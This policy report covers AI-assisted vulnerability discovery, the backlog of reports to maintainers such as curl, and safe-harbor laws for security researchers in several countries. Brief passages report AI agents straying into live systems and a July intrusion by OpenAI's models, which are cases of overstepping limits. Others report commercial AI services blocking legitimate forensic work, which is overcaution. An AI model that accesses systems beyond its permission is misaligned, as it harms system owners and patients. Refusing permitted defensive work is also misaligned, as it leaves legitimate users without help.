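| AISLE | OpenSSL | Open source | All 12 flaws in one release |
| Anthropic | Over 1,000 open-source projects | Open source | 5,087 findings reported |
| Mozilla | Firefox | Its own code | 271 flaws found with one model |
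| Google | Chrome | Its own code | 1,072 fixed in two versions, including outsiders' finds |
| Glasswing partners | Their own products and systems | Their own code | Over 10,000 serious flaws |
| Mandiant | A client's code | Contract | Over 100 critical flaws in two days |
| Varonis | Microsoft Copilot, a live service | Outsiders, with no reported agreement | One attack, since repaired |

AISLE and Anthropic have used AI on a large scale to protect open-source software they don't own. This refutes the broadest version of the critics' claim, which is that the law stops people from using AI to protect other people's software. The narrower version is about closed products and live systems, where the Varonis researchers are the only outsiders in the table.

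The law could explain that shortage, but so could several other things. Flaws are easier to find with source code and the standard tools that detect memory errors. AI developers chose to scan open-source projects because so much other software depends on them. A company that finds flaws in its own hospital portal has no reason to announce how many. Weak AI is a less likely explanation, since AI agents strayed into several live systems in the summer of 2026.

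### The surge in published flaws

The CVE catalogue gives a wider view because it includes flaws from every kind of finder. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts the new entries each month in *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026). Its monthly counts add up to about 47,800 for all of 2025 and about 109,300 for 2026 up to 5 December. November 2026 had 17,223 new entries, more than four times the monthly average for 2025.

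FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, predicted in June that there would be about 66,000 new entries in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). The total passed that number in September. About 41% of the entries published in 2025 were rated high or critical, compared with 46% in November 2026, so the increase doesn't consist mainly of trivial flaws.

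The number of entries was growing before AI became good at this work. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* dates an earlier acceleration to October 2022. Reporting habits also affect the count. The Linux project began assigning its own identifiers in 2024 and added thousands of entries for old bug fixes. Still, the monthly average took three years to double, from about 2,050 in 2022 to about 4,000 in 2025, and the monthly count then quadrupled in less than a year. Epoch AI (2026) attributes some of the jump to easier discovery and some to greater interest in looking for bugs.

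No single campaign explains the rise. *Policy Pulse* quotes a GitHub official as saying that no reporter accounts for more than about 3% of the volume and no project for more than about 7%. Anthropic's scan of open-source projects had produced only 230 CVE records by November, although its Glasswing partners would have published others for their own products.

An entry in the catalogue doesn't record whether the finder had permission, so the catalogue can't be used to settle the legal question. It also mostly covers software that is distributed for others to install. A flaw in a portal that a hospital built for itself may never get a number, even if an outsider finds it and the hospital fixes it the same day.

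By the middle of the year, attackers had exploited few of the flaws found with AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, examined 1,061 flaws whose finders credited AI and confirmed that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. That was about the same rate as for all flaws. According to The Next Web (2026), the number of published flaws rose 45% in the first half of the year from the previous six months, while the number known to be exploited rose 10%. These figures suggest that many of the newly found flaws were of little interest to criminals. But the data end in June, before the steepest rise, and attackers may take months to use a flaw.

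### From a finding to a fix

Anthropic's open-source scan is the best place to follow findings to repair, because its dashboard counts them at each stage. A candidate is a suspected flaw that nobody has checked. Anthropic sends some candidates to one of six outside security firms, which try to reproduce the flaw before anyone tells the maintainers. It reports others directly without that check, in some cases at the maintainers' request. The table combines three snapshots. The May figures come from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic's Glasswing update, and the August figures come mainly from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

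| | 22 May | Late August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Identifiers | 88 | 462 | 733 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 18% | 12% |

The law firm memorandum compared 97 fixes with 6,202 serious flaws, but the two figures cover different groups. The 6,202 were candidates that the model had rated high or critical, while the 97 were fixes for flaws of any severity. By then, maintainers had fixed 75 (14%) of the roughly 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported.

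The largest losses come before maintainers are involved. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 6,009 as real. But only 1,862 of the findings reported to maintainers had come through the firms. Some of the other confirmed findings were duplicates of known bugs, and Anthropic says many more are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them. So thousands of probable flaws in widely used software are on a private list. Park and Thomas heard about similar stockpiles in their interviews, but Anthropic's stockpile is due to a shortage of labour rather than a fear of being sued.

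Disclose.io partly blamed Anthropic's human review for the gap between the 2,300 findings that Anthropic had reported by late August and the 462 identifiers. Review takes place before a report goes out, so it explains why so few candidates had reached a maintainer, but it can't explain much of that gap.

There were fewer identifiers than reports mainly because maintainers had fixed few of the flaws. Projects tend to assign an identifier around the time they prepare a fix, and the two totals have stayed close, with 462 identifiers and 421 fixes in August and 733 identifiers and 629 fixes in November. Maintainers also choose whether to publish an advisory, and some fix flaws without one. Others may have rejected incorrect reports.

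Counting rules distort the comparison further. The total for identifiers adds CVE records to advisories in GitHub's separate catalogue, so a flaw that has both can be counted twice. Grouping bugs lowers the count. Mozilla put 316 bugs it had found internally for one version of Firefox under three CVE identifiers. A low number of identifiers therefore doesn't prove that few flaws were real or that few were fixed.

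Many flaws lack a fix only partly because they were reported recently. The share of reported flaws with a fix fell between August and November because the number of reports more than doubled while the number of fixes grew by half. But even if all 629 fixes were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by late August, only about 27% of those flaws would have had a fix nearly ten weeks later. The true figure is probably lower, since some fixes must have been for newer reports, though Anthropic says it may miss fixes that projects make without announcing them.

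Outsiders have questioned the totals. In response to the May figures, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. To address the secrecy, Anthropic keeps a public ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding. Once the details are public, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. A match proves that Anthropic had written the finding down by a certain date and has not altered it since, but not that the flaw is real or serious.

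Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, found that the ledger did not match the dashboard. The ledger marked 202 findings as fixed, while the dashboard counted 421. The ledger also listed 245 findings as withdrawn, which made Garrity doubt Anthropic's statement that more than 90% of the reviewed findings were real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a withdrawn entry may be a duplicate of a known bug or may have moved to a new entry after an edit, so the withdrawals are weaker evidence than they seem. The same page also reports that Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates of its other findings, which supports Garrity's broader caution.

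Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Among findings that both the AI model and the maintainers rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them. Such cases should become more common the longer findings wait in the queue.

### What curl's developers received

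Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, which runs in phones, cars and televisions, has published detailed accounts of the reports the project receives. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he describes accepting an offer to have someone with access to Mythos Preview scan curl's 178,000 lines of code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl team concluded that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was an ordinary bug.

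*Policy Pulse* treats this as a sign that 80% of AI-generated reports are invalid, but five findings from one scan are too few to support that. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone. One in five is also slightly better than curl's usual rate. After the project closed its bug bounty in early 2026, about 15 or 16% of reports proved to be vulnerabilities, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

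A larger test followed in November, after curl enrolled in a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes an automated email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last misread the problem so badly that its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. In total, 41 of the 45 reports described something worth fixing, but only 11% were vulnerabilities, partly because the team had recently raised its standard for what counts as one.

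Calling such reports invalid hides the work they create. A maintainer can quickly delete a fabricated report once it is clearly false. A long, accurate report about a minor bug takes more work, because someone has to understand it, decide whether it matters to security, and write a fix. Stenberg writes that fabricated reports have practically disappeared since the spring and that the large number of good ones is a harder problem. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that by May reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day. By the time it wrote up the November scan, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 published in the project's whole history before May.

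Some of these reports are valuable. In September an Anthropic employee used the scanner to find a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it. The curl project enrolled in the service weeks later, so the employee had no special permission at the time, but did not need any. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours, moved its next release forward by two weeks, and shipped the fix on 14 October with fixes for 21 less serious flaws.

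The work has exhausted the team. According to Stenberg, curl accepted no vulnerability reports during July while the maintainers rested and improved other parts of the software. Even people who had found flaws legally could not report them to curl that month. The project has since changed how it takes in minor flaws.

### Getting the fix installed

The data are poorest for the last step, installing the fix. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, and Anthropic warns there that the fix may not be widely installed.

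Google's account of Chrome shows why fixes reach users late even under good conditions. Chrome's code is public, so attackers can study a fix as soon as developers add it, and the fix can take weeks to reach most users by the ordinary route. Google therefore moves fixes for serious flaws straight into the current version. Triage, repair, testing and release can take as little as one or two days. Chrome then downloads the update automatically, but the update takes effect only after a restart, which people put off. Google is working on ways to replace parts of the browser while it is running.

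A flaw in a library takes longer to eliminate, because every product that contains the library needs its own update. Google counts more than 2,300 outside components in Chrome and related projects, and ships about 1,700 of them to users in some form. It checks public databases for flaws in these components. The maker of a home router may not, in which case the router could go years without a fix that curl released in October.

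### Backlogs and searches nobody attempted

Disclose.io argues that triage now limits disclosure programs more than researchers' goodwill does. It campaigns for safe harbors, so it had little reason to play down researchers' fear of legal action. Help Net Security's account of the FIRST forecast also names human capacity as the constraint. Evidence from open source supports both. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down, curl stopped taking reports for a month, and thousands of confirmed findings are waiting for someone to send them. Removing every legal risk would not help these projects fix flaws faster, and it might delay fixes for the important ones by giving maintainers more reports to sort through.

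A backlog shows that people found more flaws in the places they searched than maintainers could handle. It contains nothing from systems that finders avoided, such as a hospital portal. The interviews and surveys suggest that some finders do avoid such systems for legal reasons, and counts of reported flaws can neither confirm nor rule that out.

The two views don't conflict, because different people repair different software. The exhaustion of curl's volunteers doesn't show whether a hospital portal's vendor could handle ten reports. Companies that pay their developers have repaired flaws much faster. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. Businesses used a scanning tool sold by Anthropic to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says this went faster than its open-source work mainly because the businesses were fixing their own code.

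That comparison favours companies that had already decided to look for flaws. A vendor that has never invited reports may have the staff to fix its product but too little incentive to do it promptly. Legal protection for people who find flaws would not give a small vendor the staff to read a hundred AI-written reports, and even Google had to change its bounty program to cope with such reports.

The value of outside finders also depends on whether the vendor searches its own code. Outsiders supplied only about a tenth of the security bugs that Mozilla fixed in April, and that share could shrink as Mozilla's own tools improve. A vendor that doesn't search relies on outsiders to find any flaw it doesn't come across by chance. If it also forbids outside testing, legal barriers could leave many flaws unfound, even while open-source maintainers have more reports than they can read.

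## How countries protect security researchers

Several countries already give outside researchers some of the protection that others are still debating, so comparing the two groups could show how much the law deters research. Some of these protections are weaker than others because they are instructions to prosecutors, which a government can withdraw, rather than statutes that a defendant can rely on in court.

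### The American rules

In May 2022 the US Justice Department adopted a policy that federal prosecutors should decline a CFAA case if the evidence shows that the defendant intended to do good-faith security research and did it. To qualify, a person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harming anyone, and use the results mainly to make that kind of device or service safer. Looking for flaws to extort the owner doesn't count. Prosecutors must also consult the department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the CFAA.

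A finder needs no credentials to qualify under the policy and has no explicit duty to report, but one who kept a flaw secret would struggle to show that they had used the discovery to improve security. The policy has no special rule for automated tools. If a finder used an AI agent, a prosecutor would have to ask whether the finder had set up the agent to avoid harm.

disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) points out that the policy doesn't create a right that a defendant can enforce. A later attorney general could rewrite it without asking Congress, and it doesn't stop a vendor from suing. The policy may also have changed little. Leonard Bailey, the former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, who helped to bring it about, said in a 2026 talk quoted by *Policy Pulse* that the department had "never been interested in prosecuting good faith computer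 security research". If so, the policy mostly put existing practice in writing, which still has some value for finders who couldn't have known what prosecutors were thinking.

The exemption from section 1201 of the DMCA is a binding regulation, but it covers much less. The statute has a permanent exception for security testing, but it applies only with the permission of the computer's owner or operator. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. Exemptions in 2006 and 2010 let people test for security flaws caused by the copy protection on music CDs and video games. The current exemption, for software more generally, began in 2015 and at first covered only consumer devices, voting machines, cars and some medical implants. The 2018 version dropped the list of devices, and the 2021 version dropped a condition that the research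 break no other law.

The current version of the exemption lets a finder bypass the lock on software in a device they lawfully acquired, or on someone else's system with the owner's or operator's authorization. The purpose must be good-faith research, and the finder must work in an environment designed to avoid harm. The finder has no duty to report flaws. The exemption covers someone who decrypts the firmware of their own router, but not someone who tests a hospital portal without permission. By its own terms, it is not a defence under other laws, including the CFAA.

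The exemption expires in October 2027 unless the Librarian renews it. Four petitioners asked for renewal by the August 2026 deadline, including the computer scientists Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin and a trade association of vehicle suppliers. Comments closed on 28 September. Earlier that month, *Policy Pulse* called renewal likely because nobody had filed an objection. Renewals have been routine, but a researcher planning a three-year project can't be sure that its last year will be legal.

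In 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against a new exemption for people who bypass the controls on generative AI models to study their behaviour, mainly because it thought the obstacles to this research came from the platforms' control over access rather than from section 1201.

A 2016 computer crime law in the US state of Washington excludes "white hat security research" from its definition of access "without authorization". The term means good-faith testing done mainly to promote security or safety. The exclusion protects researchers from state charges in Washington, but not from federal charges or charges in other states.

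### Dutch practice and the laws of Belgium and Portugal

EU cybersecurity rules oblige many companies to accept reports of flaws from outsiders but give those outsiders no legal protection (Rampášek and Mesarčík, 2025, *Rethinking Cybersecurity Research Governance*). The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law for essential services, only encourages member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers, so protection depends on the country.

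The Netherlands has the longest record of protecting security researchers. In 2013 its national cybersecurity centre published a guide to disclosing security flaws, and the Public Prosecution Service told prosecutors how to treat people who follow it. Unauthorised access remains a crime, but prosecutors consider whether the person acted in an important public interest, whether the actions were proportionate, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. Researchers are expected to report flaws to the owner promptly and in confidence. Prosecutors can bring a case even if the owner has promised not to complain.

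In 2013 a Dutch court fined Henk Krol, a politician, 750 euros for using someone else's login to open patient files at a diagnostic centre. The court accepted that exposing weak security served the public, but found that Krol had opened and printed more than he needed to make the point. In 2014 a court in The Hague convicted a man who had repeatedly entered a server at the Groene Hart hospital and copied patient data. By contrast, Dutch prosecutors closed the case of Victor Gevers, a security researcher who guessed the password to Donald Trump's Twitter account in 2020 and tried to alert the people responsible. They accepted that Gevers had got in, but concluded that he had behaved as an ethical hacker should.

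Belgium went further and changed its law. Since February 2023, anyone who looks for flaws without fraudulent intent or intent to harm has had a defence against the main hacking offences, provided they do no more than is necessary and proportionate to verify the flaw. They don't need the owner's consent, but in return they must report what they find. A 2024 law tightened the deadlines, requiring a short notice within 24 hours of the discovery and a full report within 72 hours, both sent to the organisation and the national cybersecurity agency. They may not publish without the agency's consent, and some sensitive state systems are off limits without a written agreement.

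Portugal's government amended the country's cybercrime law in December 2025, with effect from April 2026. Unlawful access is no longer punishable if the researcher's only aim is to find flaws that they did not create and to improve security by disclosing them. The researcher must report immediately to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, may not seek payment beyond ordinary professional earnings, and must delete data within ten days of the repair. The law bans certain techniques, including phishing, password theft, installing malware and overwhelming a service with traffic. The researcher also loses protection by disrupting the service, altering data or breaking data protection law.

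| Rule | Main conditions | Duty to report | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US charging policy, 2022 | Good-faith purpose, methods designed to avoid harm | None stated | Federal prosecutors should decline to charge |
| DMCA exemption, current until October 2027 | The same, on a lawfully acquired device or with authorization | None | Lifts the ban on breaking digital locks, but not on tools for it |
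| Dutch prosecution policy, 2013 | Public interest, proportionate and least intrusive methods | Promptly and in confidence, to the owner | Prosecutors usually decline to charge |
| Belgian law, 2023 | No intent to harm, nothing beyond what is necessary | Within 24 hours, then in full within 72 | Removes the main hacking offences |
| Portuguese law, 2025 | No disruption, no banned techniques, no extra profit | Immediately | Makes unlawful access unpunishable |

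All five are open to finders without a university post or a professional title, and none has separate rules for AI agents. The reporting deadlines could be awkward for people who use agents, because an agent may produce dozens of suspected flaws overnight. If the Belgian deadline runs from when the agent logs a suspicion, the finder has a day to report flaws that nobody has checked. If it runs from when a person confirms the flaw, a finder with a long queue of unchecked flaws may stay protected for months without reporting them. The second reading makes more sense, because unchecked reports would overwhelm both the hospital and the agency.

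These protections also apply only within each country. A researcher in Antwerp who tests a hospital's systems in Cologne needs a defence under German law. Many portals run on cloud servers in another country, and an AI agent may not notice which country that is.

### What counts of reports and prosecutions could show

These reforms can be tested by counting reports and prosecutions before and after each one, but prosecutions can't fall far where they were already rare. By 2016, the Center for Democracy & Technology knew of only one federal prosecution of an American researcher for research, so even a perfect charging policy would barely change the total.

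Counts of reports have a different weakness, because legal protection can change where finders send them. Belgium made reporting to the national agency a condition of protection, so the agency's total should rise even if finders are only copying it on reports they used to send straight to vendors. In Germany, reform could have the opposite effect. Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026), in *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a white paper from Germany's computing society, report that volunteers afraid of prosecution go to the federal cybersecurity office (BSI) or the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, instead of to companies, and that both end up with more reports than they can easily handle. If Germany protected its finders, some of those reports would go directly to companies, and the BSI's count might drop even though more flaws were reaching the people who could fix them.

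Other changes happening at the same time also make it hard to tell how much legal protection increased reporting. Portugal's law took effect in April 2026, during the surge in published flaws. By November the CVE catalogue was gaining entries at more than four times the 2025 rate, so reports to the Portuguese centre would almost certainly have risen under the old law too. The Dutch policy predates capable AI, but it came with a national campaign for organisations to publish disclosure policies, and an organisation with a clear address for reports will receive more of them whatever prosecutors do.

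A better study would track reports about Belgian and German organisations on the same bounty platforms from 2021 to 2025, when only Belgium changed its law. If reports about organisations that had never invited testing rose faster in Belgium than in Germany, the law would be a likely reason. Organisations with their own disclosure policies would be a check, since they had already authorized testing and reports about them should change little.

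According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, British industry groups campaigning for reform say that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States all have less restrictive laws, and that none has reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. That is somewhat reassuring, since police forces usually complain when a new defence weakens their cases. But Germany doesn't belong on the list, because its law punishes access whatever the finder's motive, according to Petersen and colleagues. The programmer who exposed Modern Solution's database was convicted under it. The American protection is a policy rather than a legal defence, so defendants can't use it to defeat a charge. The comparison therefore depends on the Netherlands, Belgium and France. In France, the national cybersecurity agency may keep a good-faith finder's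 report from prosecutors, but the finder has no general defence.

The CyberUp Campaign argues in an April 2026 report, summarised in SecurityBrief UK's *Campaign urges UK cyber law reform to back researchers* (2026), that Britain's lag behind other countries harms recruitment, investment and cyber defence. British law does lag, but comparing statutes can't show whether that causes those harms.

### Latvia and Germany

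Latvia's defence ministry consulted on a safe harbor for researchers from 29 July to 28 August 2026. The draft would let anyone probe the systems of essential and important service providers, which may include hospitals. Researchers could access only the data needed to find the flaw, and could not burden the system disproportionately or endanger its security, data or continued operation. Organisations that received a report would have to repair the flaw and tell the national cyber authority.

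The ministry's explanatory note adds that organisations can't use restrictive program terms to narrow these rights. That would be an important change, because Park and Thomas's interviewees mentioned contract law more often than any other legal risk, and the protections in the table above mainly concern criminal law or digital locks.

*Policy Pulse* found two weaknesses in the draft. The operative text doesn't mention the finder's intent, although the ministry addressed its invitation to "good-faith security researchers". The draft also doesn't change Latvia's criminal code. According to the note, access within the rules would not count as the crime of arbitrary access, but the note doesn't bind prosecutors or judges. Finders have reason to want firmer protection. In June, Latvian police opened criminal proceedings against Elvis Strazdiņš, a cybersecurity expert who had publicly analysed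 a breach at the state forestry company.

Germany came close to reform in November 2024, when its justice ministry published a draft under which access would not be unauthorised if the person meant to find a flaw, meant to report it to the operator, the maker or the BSI, and did only what was necessary to find it. The governing coalition collapsed within days. The next coalition promised legal certainty for security research in its founding agreement, but the law had not changed when Petersen and colleagues published their white paper in August 2026. They held three workshops that spring and summer with participants from security research, the car industry and civil society.

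The 2024 wording might not have protected the Modern Solution programmer. Finding the password in the software would have been lawful, but trying it on the live database would have been lawful only if a court accepted that the test was necessary to identify the flaw. The programmer could reasonably have argued that it was, since a password in a file may be out of date, but prosecutors could have answered that the company could check this itself.

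Another German proposal could make finders less willing to report flaws. In July 2026 the interior ministry drafted a reform of the intelligence services. According to press accounts cited by *Policy Pulse*, it would have the BSI pass flaws, including those with no fix yet, to the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. Finders go to the BSI because its job is defence, and some will stop if they suspect that a spy agency will use a flaw before anyone repairs it. The same risk exists wherever a safe harbor depends on reporting to the state, as in Belgium and Portugal.

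### Britain's long argument

British campaigners have tried to add a defence for security researchers to successive bills. In 2022 Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer, proposed one for testers of connected products. One version, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Bill Debate* (2022), depended on whether the owner would have consented had they known the circumstances and the reasons for the test. If the product belonged to a hospital, this rule would leave much of the decision to the hospital. A hospital with a policy against testing would plainly not have consented, and if it had never considered the matter, a jury would have to guess.

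The CyberUp Campaign has since preferred a public-interest test. Under the draft in its *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill submission* (2026), the accused would have to prove that their actions were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or were justified in the public interest. Putting the burden of proof on the accused partly addresses the worry about criminals, but an honest researcher could still be charged and have to win at trial.

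The government accepted the principle in December 2025, when the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence with "certain safeguards". The King's Speech in May 2026 included plans to amend the Act through the Home Office's National Security Bill. People briefed on the plans told The Record that the defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop once they identified a flaw, so they could not confirm that it was real. They would also have to be British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, and do the tests themselves, without directing others. About 300 people, or 0.4% of the sector's workforce, hold that accreditation. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, said such requirements would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

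The plan suits AI particularly badly. Officials had not addressed whether a test run by an AI agent would count as done personally, and a ban on directing others suggests that it might not. Researchers would also have to stop at the first sign of a flaw and so could not reproduce it, the step Mozilla relies on to weed out false alarms. A British finder who obeyed the rule would have to report every suspected flaw to the hospital and leave the hospital to check it. Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7 argued in Computer Weekly that companies need at least a public-interest defence to use defensive AI tools at scale.

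The Home Office says it is still refining the proposal with industry. Meanwhile, some British police officers reassure researchers informally. One researcher told a senior officer about entering a criminal's network during an investigation, and the officer said not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Dutch prosecutors apply a similar test, but they have put it in writing, so employers and insurers can read it.

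MPs and peers have also used a separate bill, on Cyber Security and Resilience, to propose a more modest step, a review of the Computer Misuse Act. In February 2026 MPs put forward two clauses that would have required ministers to carry out a review, then withdrew them after ministers gave assurances, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill*. Liberal Democrat, Conservative and independent crossbench peers revived the idea as Amendment 164. It would give ministers 12 months after the bill becomes law to publish a review of whether a defence to unauthorised access is necessary or desirable, covering the safeguards it would need and the approaches of other countries, according to UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026). The peers' committee had not reached the amendment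 by 3 September. The bill has since left the Lords, and MPs were voting on the Lords' changes on 24 November, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026). Even if ministers accepted such a clause, the review would be published in late 2027 or later, and the government could still decide against a defence.

### American proposals and the state AI laws

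American reformers have proposed several changes to the CFAA, and Congress has adopted none of them. Aaron's Law, a bill introduced in 2013 after the death of the activist Aaron Swartz, would have limited the access offence to people who get around technical barriers. *Van Buren* and later rulings have achieved part of that. A statutory safe harbor would go further by turning the Justice Department's definition of good-faith research into a rule that courts must apply. Depending on its wording, it could stop private lawsuits as well as prosecutions.

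A defence that applied only to civil suits would deal with vendors, who threaten finders far more often than prosecutors charge them. But a finder would need a lawyer to argue it in court. Pfefferkorn proposes that plaintiffs who fall short of the $5,000 threshold pay the defendant's legal fees. A lawyer who expects the vendor to pay might take the case of a finder with no money, and vendors would risk more by making weak threats. Park and Thomas heard that many vendors gave up as soon as a lawyer appeared, so cheaper access to lawyers might help more finders than a new defence that few could afford to use.

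Recent federal action has favoured vetted firms instead. On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that lets approved private companies carry out offensive operations against cybercriminals. The memorandum left the CFAA unchanged, according to *Policy Pulse*, and it does not protect someone who finds a security flaw and wants to warn a hospital.

State AI laws don't protect researchers either. In August 2026 disclose.io reviewed ten bills on advanced AI from seven states. Four were already law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. None of the ten contains a safe harbor for good-faith research that uses an AI model, and none makes researchers liable for anything. The bills regulate large AI developers, who must plan for catastrophic risks, and most of the bills list cyberattacks among those risks.

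Disclose.io fears the bills could indirectly hinder security testers, because a developer with a legal duty to guard against cyberattacks has another reason to refuse requests that look like hacking, and its model often can't distinguish a tester from a thief. The bills typically set thresholds of more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and no ordinary test of a portal comes near them. But developers filter a capability regardless of the size of the job. Disclose.io calls this effect an inference, and the filters came before most of the laws. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion by OpenAI's models, commercial AI services blocked its staff's first attempts at forensic analysis, so the staff switched to an openly available model on their own machines.

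Connecticut has the most careful definition of a cyberattack, limiting it to access without authorization, or beyond it, that impairs a system or its data. Developers therefore don't have to plan for authorized tests as a risk. The definition doesn't help someone who tests a system without the owner's permission. Disclose.io also wants each law to state that developers need not restrict good-faith research on systems the user is authorized to test. A developer's lawyers could then cite that provision if an auditor asked why the model answers requests for help with such research.

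### Intent or outcome

Legislators who write a safe harbor have to decide whether it still protects a researcher whose well-meant test goes wrong. Washington State's definition depends almost entirely on the researcher's purpose, while Latvia's draft depends largely on results. Under the draft, a researcher whose test endangers the system loses protection, however careful they were. *Policy Pulse* objects that the draft covers only "the research that turned out fine", and that people need protection most when something has gone wrong.

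AI agents make the choice matter more. Suppose each request has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking a fragile part of a hospital portal, independent of the others. A person who sends 200 requests has about a 2% chance of causing a failure, while an agent that sends 5,000 has about a 39% chance. Under a rule based on results, a finder using the agent would lose protection about two times in five, even with the same intentions as the person who sent 200 requests.

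A hospital could use the same arithmetic to defend the Latvian approach. The agent is about twenty times as likely to cause a failure, and the finder's good intentions don't help patients who can't reach their records. A rule based only on purpose would give the finder no legal reason to slow the agent down. It would also protect someone who typed "find the flaws in this portal", set no limits and left the agent running unattended.

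Latvia's explanatory note tells researchers not to act unless they are certain that an action is safe, and resolves doubts in the system owner's favour. Nobody can be certain that it is safe to send 5,000 requests to a system they have never seen from the inside. The note also forbids using a flaw to verify its impact, which creates the same difficulty as the British plan. This ban would be hardest on finders who suspect that one patient can open another's file, because the only way to prove it is to open one, and the draft forbids endangering confidentiality. Finders in Portugal have a similar problem, because medical records are among the most protected kinds of personal data, and a finder who opens a stranger's record may have broken data protection law and lost the defence.

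A finder can test for that flaw without reading a stranger's file. They can open one account for themselves and another for a relative who agrees, then have the agent try to reach the second account from the first. The access may still be unauthorised, but the test exposes no outsider's record, and a judge could clearly tell whether the finder did only what was necessary and proportionate.

Under most of the enacted rules, protection depends on how the finder behaved. The American policy requires methods "designed to avoid any harm", the Belgian law forbids going beyond what is necessary, and Dutch prosecutors ask whether a gentler method was available. This works reasonably well for AI agents, because the finder makes the important choices before the agent starts. They can cap the rate of requests, restrict which addresses the agent contacts, forbid it to change data, and make it stop at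 the first error or exposed record. A finder who did all that and still crashed the portal would have a good case under any of these rules. Someone who let an agent collect thousands of files would not, since Krol took far fewer and his defence still failed.

*Policy Pulse* suggests a compromise for Latvia. The law would require good intent, and harm to the system would create a presumption against the finder, who could rebut it. If a hospital's portal crashed during a test by an AI agent, the hospital would have to show that the test caused the crash. The finder would then have to show that the agent had sensible limits, because the finder knows how the test was set up. The agent's log would be the main evidence, and its accuracy could be checked against the hospital's own records. Finders would therefore have a strong reason to keep complete logs, though a log showing that the finder ignored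 a warning would defeat the defence.

### Criminals who claim good faith

Opponents of a defence worry that criminals will use it. In a House of Lords debate in March 2026, one speaker warned against "a perverse incentive" that would let people with malicious intent escape (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). According to The Record, the government is also understood to fear that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. The worry has some basis in fact, since Uber's intruders signed a paper describing their data theft as research.

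A duty to report quickly is the best protection against thieves who claim to be researchers. The Belgian law requires anyone who wants the defence to tell both the victim and the government about the break-in within a day, which removes most reasons for breaking in. The Uber intruders would not have met this requirement, and copying 600,000 licence numbers would have put them far over the limit of what was needed to verify a flaw. Their demand for money would also have been evidence of bad intent.

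Some cases would remain difficult. If police caught an intruder a few hours after entry, before the deadline, the intruder could say that a report was on its way. Investigators would have to look for other evidence of intent, such as stolen data, hidden back doors or messages to buyers. A criminal could also report one flaw honestly and sell another. These problems would slow some prosecutions but rarely make them impossible, and prosecutors already have to prove intent for many crimes. The Dutch convictions show that courts can accept a public interest in exposing bad security and still punish someone who went too far.

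AI makes it harder to tell honest researchers from criminals during the attack, before any report arrives. Hospital staff who see thousands of strange requests can't wait a day to learn whether the sender is honest. They may shut the portal down or pay for an emergency investigation, and the hospital bears that disruption and expense even if the finder's report arrives the next morning. Finders could reduce both by labelling their traffic with a name and a contact address, as some bug bounty programs already ask. A criminal could copy the label, so staff would still have to check, but a phone call is less disruptive than closing the portal.

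### Who bears the damage

Operators' fears about fragile systems are reasonable even if every researcher is honest. Hospitals run old equipment, and some can't take a portal offline to repair it without cancelling appointments. For this reason, HCA Healthcare asks people not to test products in active use. Under a safe harbor that removes the need for consent, such as Belgium's, the hospital can't decide whether to allow such tests.

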